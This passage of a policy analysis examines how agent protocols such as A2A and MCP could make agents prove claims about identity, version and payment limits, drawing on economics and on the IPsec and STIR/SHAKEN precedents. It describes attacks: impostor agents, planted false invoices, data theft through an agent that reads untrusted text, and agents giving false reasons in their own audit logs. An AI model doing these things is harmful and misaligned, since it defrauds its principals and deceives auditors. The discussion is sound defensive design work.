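Fane's highest level makes an agent eligible for high-trust operations such as payments. The system penalizes an agent for acting outside its declared capabilities, but `payment:process` is a single capability with no amount attached. If the invoice agent paid €9,000 without approval, it would still be acting within its declared capabilities.

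The draft also has an optional field for an agent's purpose, which is the closest it comes to a behavior claim. Verifiers MUST NOT reject an agent for leaving it out, and MUST NOT use it to decide what the agent may do. These rules are sensible because nobody can check the field.

Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, takes a different approach and offers protocol designers a worksheet. For each claim, they state who verifies it and how, what keeps the check current, what happens if it fails, and exactly what a client may conclude if it succeeds. Part of the worksheet for the invoice agent might look like this:

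| Claim | Check | What keeps it current | If the check fails | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by the named firm | Signature, using a key the company got from the firm | Key status before each invoice | Refuse the agent | The holder of the firm's key signed this card |
| Runs version 3.2 | Attestation report against published hashes | A new nonce | Withhold the invoices | The attested machine loaded version 3.2 |
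| Never pays more than €5,000 without approval | Attested wrapper that checks each payment | A new report with each answer | Withhold the payment credential | This request went through the known checks |

The last column is the most useful, because it distinguishes a signed promise from a proven one. Bu also insists that to show it implements a check, software must reject a bad example as well as complete a successful exchange. A2A's maintainers could apply that test to their software kits without waiting for a standard. Bu's draft is informational and would not by itself verify anything about an agent. Another draft, by Sharif, similarly separates identity, authorization, attestation, evidence and trust.

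### Signed skills and checkable results

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the skills that agents list on their own cards with signed credentials. A skill's distributor would sign a credential tied to one agent's identity, so another agent could not copy it. Before sending work, a client would check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether it is current, and whether the skill needs more permissions than the agent has. A separate identity card would link the agent to its developer, code package, operator and place of deployment, with a signature for each.

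This would stop an impostor from using a genuine agent's credentials. But an attacker could act as its own distributor, so clients would still have to decide which distributors to trust. The credential also wouldn't show that the agent processes invoices correctly or stays within the €5,000 limit. InterSAGE is so far a design, and Zou and colleagues have left performance measurements to later papers.

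*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes an extension to A2A and MCP that covers an agent's results instead of its card. The agent attaches a record to each important statement, giving the source and a way to check it. This could fix the broken chain in Zhou's work, because the paying agent would fetch the €900 invoice from the company's own files and reject the first agent's report of €4,900.

The check relies on the source being accurate, and an attacker who controls the address where the source is stored can put a false invoice there. Kadaboina, an independent researcher, has published the extension with working Python code. A model checker found no errors in 38,563 states of the record-keeping process. This is good evidence that the process is consistent, but the agent's own behavior is explicitly out of scope.

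In the same project, Kadaboina treats evidence for a skill as weak if the agent merely declares the skill, because the agent is its own source, and as strong if a third party has tested it.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a companion extension that covers promises about rules, has the calling agent record which clause of the other agent's policy it considered before each action and why it went ahead. An auditor could follow the agent's reasoning afterwards, but the agent writes the record itself and could give a false reason.

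### MCP annotations and NIST's standards work

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Staff from GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in production. The MCP interest group's charter lists four draft proposals under discussion.

These proposals could mainly help clients notice dangerous combinations of capabilities, though none would prove that a tool behaves as labeled. For example, an attacker could steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can send messages outside the company. If the purchasing agent's tools were labeled correctly, its client could require approval for outgoing email once the agent had read a supplier's invoice. Under the maintainers' hint-or-contract test, the client could use such labels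 as warnings but would need firmer controls to guarantee that no data leaves the company.

NIST is at an even earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to support industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that agents and tools often have no identifier that works everywhere.

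The agency has since published a summary of the comments, and its staff released a set of design tenets in October. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still lists the project as "potential". A purchasing rule could eventually refer to NIST's work, but that work does not currently require any agent to prove anything.

### Why the market may not supply proof

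The economic case for a requirement starts with George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, which shows how good products can disappear when buyers cannot recognize them. Suppose half of all invoice agents are careful and half are careless:

| | Worth to a buyer per year | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | €1,000 | €700 |
| Careless agent | €200 | €100 |

A buyer who can't tell careful agents from careless ones will pay at most their average value, €600. A careful agent costs more than that to run, so its provider leaves the market. Only careless agents remain, and the price falls to €200, although buyers would have paid €700 or more for a careful one.

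Akerlof noted that brand names and guarantees can prevent this. They work for agents only if the client can tell which firm it is dealing with. Proof of identity is therefore valuable even though it shows nothing about conduct. It lets a firm earn or lose a reputation for keeping promises that nobody can check in advance.

One argument against requiring proof is that careful providers will offer it voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, showed when this happens. Suppose four agents are worth €1,000, €800, €600 and €400, and each provider can prove its agent's value for free. If nobody offers proof, buyers will pay the average, €700. The providers of the two best agents can get more by proving their agents' value. The remaining two agents are then worth €500 on average, so the provider of the €600 agent also offers proof. Buyers then know that the agent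 without proof is the worst. Economists call this unraveling.

The process can stop early if proof costs money. With a cost of €250:

```text
€1,000 agent:    1,000 − 250 = 750, more than 700, so it offers proof

average of the others:    (800 + 600 + 400) / 3 = 600

€800 agent:      800 − 250 = 550, less than 600, so it stays silent
```

Only the best provider offers proof, and buyers cannot distinguish the other three. Requiring proof would reveal all four values, but it would make every provider pay €250. If cost is the main obstacle, automating the proof is a better first step than requiring it.

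Unraveling also depends on buyers treating nondisclosure as a bad sign. MCP clients are supposed to do this by applying pessimistic defaults when annotations are missing, but the protocol's maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults, so developers lose little by leaving annotations out. A requirement could fix this if clients enforced it.

More fundamentally, Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers could stay silent but could not lie. That assumption roughly holds for a signature from a known key, but a provider can write a false sentence on an agent card. The provider may not even know how often its own agent would break the €5,000 limit. The economic argument therefore supports requiring proof where reliable proof is easy to produce. Elsewhere, requiring providers to make the claim would only add unverified claims.

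### Objections to a requirement

The most serious objection is false assurance. People took the browser padlock to mean that a site was honest, and a language model that reads "verified agent" in its context could make the same mistake. Bu's worksheet partly answers this, because a client that receives "the holder of the firm's key signed this card" has less room to misread the claim. The client's ordinary code, not the model, should also decide which approvals the result allows the agent to skip.

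Another worry is that a requirement would freeze an immature design. The drafts overlap so much that Fane warns readers that other drafts also use the abbreviation "AIP". Fane's draft also requires every agent to use the same type of key, which would be hard to change once thousands of agents depended on it.

The usual reply to such proposals is that developers should experiment first. Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools have a `_meta` field for developers' own data, and the protocol's maintainers recommend trying an idea there before proposing a standard. A2A's extensions serve the same purpose. But ordinary clients ignore fields they don't recognize, so a trial among developers who have agreed to support a proof can't show how well it works with those who haven't.

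Meeting a requirement may cost small publishers more than their agents earn. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes levels of trust to address this. Agents with secure hardware would get the highest level, while those without it could still take part and build a reputation at a lower one. This helps a lone developer only if clients give work to agents at the lower level. If large clients demand the highest level by default, agents without secure hardware will still be excluded from that work.

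Another objection is that verifiable claims could expose providers' trade secrets. Under InterSAGE, an agent presents a credential for each tool while clients are still searching for agents, and a competitor could use the list of tools to work out how the agent was built. Zhou's private certificates and the attested wrapper would both let a provider reveal less. The objection is weak against a signed card, which reveals little beyond the publisher's name.

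### Web Environment Integrity and the gatekeepers

One web proposal has already failed because of the objection about gatekeeping. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity to help websites detect bots and fraud without tracking people. A visitor's browser would have asked an attester, such as the maker of the device's operating system, for a signed statement that the device and its software were genuine. The site would then have decided how to treat the visitor.

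Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers opposed the plan. Critics feared that sites would shut out new browsers, modified devices or people who blocked ads, and that a few large companies would decide which software could use the web. The engineers had considered a safeguard in which browsers would sometimes withhold the statement, making it impractical for any site to reject every visitor without one. This did not satisfy the critics, and Google dropped the proposal in November 2023, keeping only a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

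The objection is weaker when a company checks an agent it is about to pay, because businesses have long asked suppliers for credentials. It is much stronger when a service checks the agents that come to it as customers, which Fane's draft would allow by letting an MCP server challenge a client and refuse the connection. A person who built their own shopping agent might then find that no large shop would deal with it.

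A protocol could avoid much of the problem by requiring proof from agents that offer services but not from those that use them. *Agent Identity Registry* also proposes that several registrars compete to serve agents. Competition should keep prices down, but it would not help an agent if the largest platforms refused to recognize its registrar.

### IPsec in IPv6

Internet engineers have already tried making security mandatory in a protocol. When they designed IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, they required every device that used it to support IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates internet traffic. In December 2011, the IETF's RFC 6434 changed this requirement (a "MUST") to a recommendation (a "SHOULD"). It noted that very simple devices might not have the resources for IPsec and that others could use different protections, such as TLS.

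The original rule was weak because it required devices to support IPsec but not to use it. Devices accepted IPv6 traffic without IPsec, so a manufacturer that left it out lost few customers. The rule also did too little about keys. The 2006 version of the requirements made devices support manually entered keys but only recommended automatic key exchange, even though two strangers on the internet have no practical way to enter matching keys by hand.

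A2A could repeat both mistakes. If it required software kits to support signed cards but let clients accept unsigned ones, most providers could keep issuing unsigned cards. If it required signatures without saying how a client connects a key to a firm, clients would receive many signatures they could not trace to a firm.

### Signed robocalls

Phone companies in the United States have a mandate with much stronger enforcement. STIR/SHAKEN is a system for signing the caller's number, meant to stop criminals from faking it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to adopt it by June 2021, and FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how it works:

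1. The caller's phone company signs the number and adds a rating, called an attestation.
2. An A means that the company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, a B that it knows only the customer, and a C that it vouches for neither.
3. The signature travels with the call.
4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the rating when deciding whether to block or label the call.

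Phone companies get their signing certificates from 11 approved authorities. They must also file a robocall prevention plan in a public database, and other phone companies must refuse calls from any company that hasn't filed. That penalty is far harsher than any in A2A.

Even so, many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that only 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company had recorded. TransNexus sells anti-robocall software and draws its figures from its customers' traffic. Signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, and many smaller companies still use older equipment. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026).

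The ratings do contain information. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-rated calls, 3.8% of B-rated calls and 7.8% of C-rated calls. But far more calls have an A than a C, so many robocalls have the best rating. Out of 1,000 calls received:

```text
A:  338 calls × 1.6% ≈ 5.4 robocalls
B:   57 calls × 3.8% ≈ 2.2 robocalls
C:   80 calls × 7.8% ≈ 6.2 robocalls

share of these robocalls with an A:  5.4 / 13.8 ≈ 39%
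```

The ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave the top rating, an A, to 71% of the calls they signed. Each company rates its own customers, who pay it to carry their calls, so it has a reason to be lenient. The signature correctly identifies the company that gave the rating, but nobody checks the rating before the call goes through.

A third party that vouches for an agent's skills could face the same temptation if the agent's provider pays its fee. The €5,000 limit would be especially easy to vouch for, because the client would discover a false claim only after a payment had gone wrong.

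The FCC's exemption for small phone companies also caused trouble. The agency gave them until June 2023 to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, then brought the deadline forward by a year for those without their own network equipment, because it found they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls. An agent protocol that excused small publishers from signing could attract attackers in the same way. Exempting low-risk tasks instead would be safer, because an attacker can easily set up a small company but gains little from an agent that receives no valuable data.

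In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules that would set out what a phone company must do before giving each rating, close gaps in who must sign, and make it easier to cut off companies that let illegal calls through. Signatures make cutting off such companies more practical, because they help investigators trace a call to the company that vouched for it.
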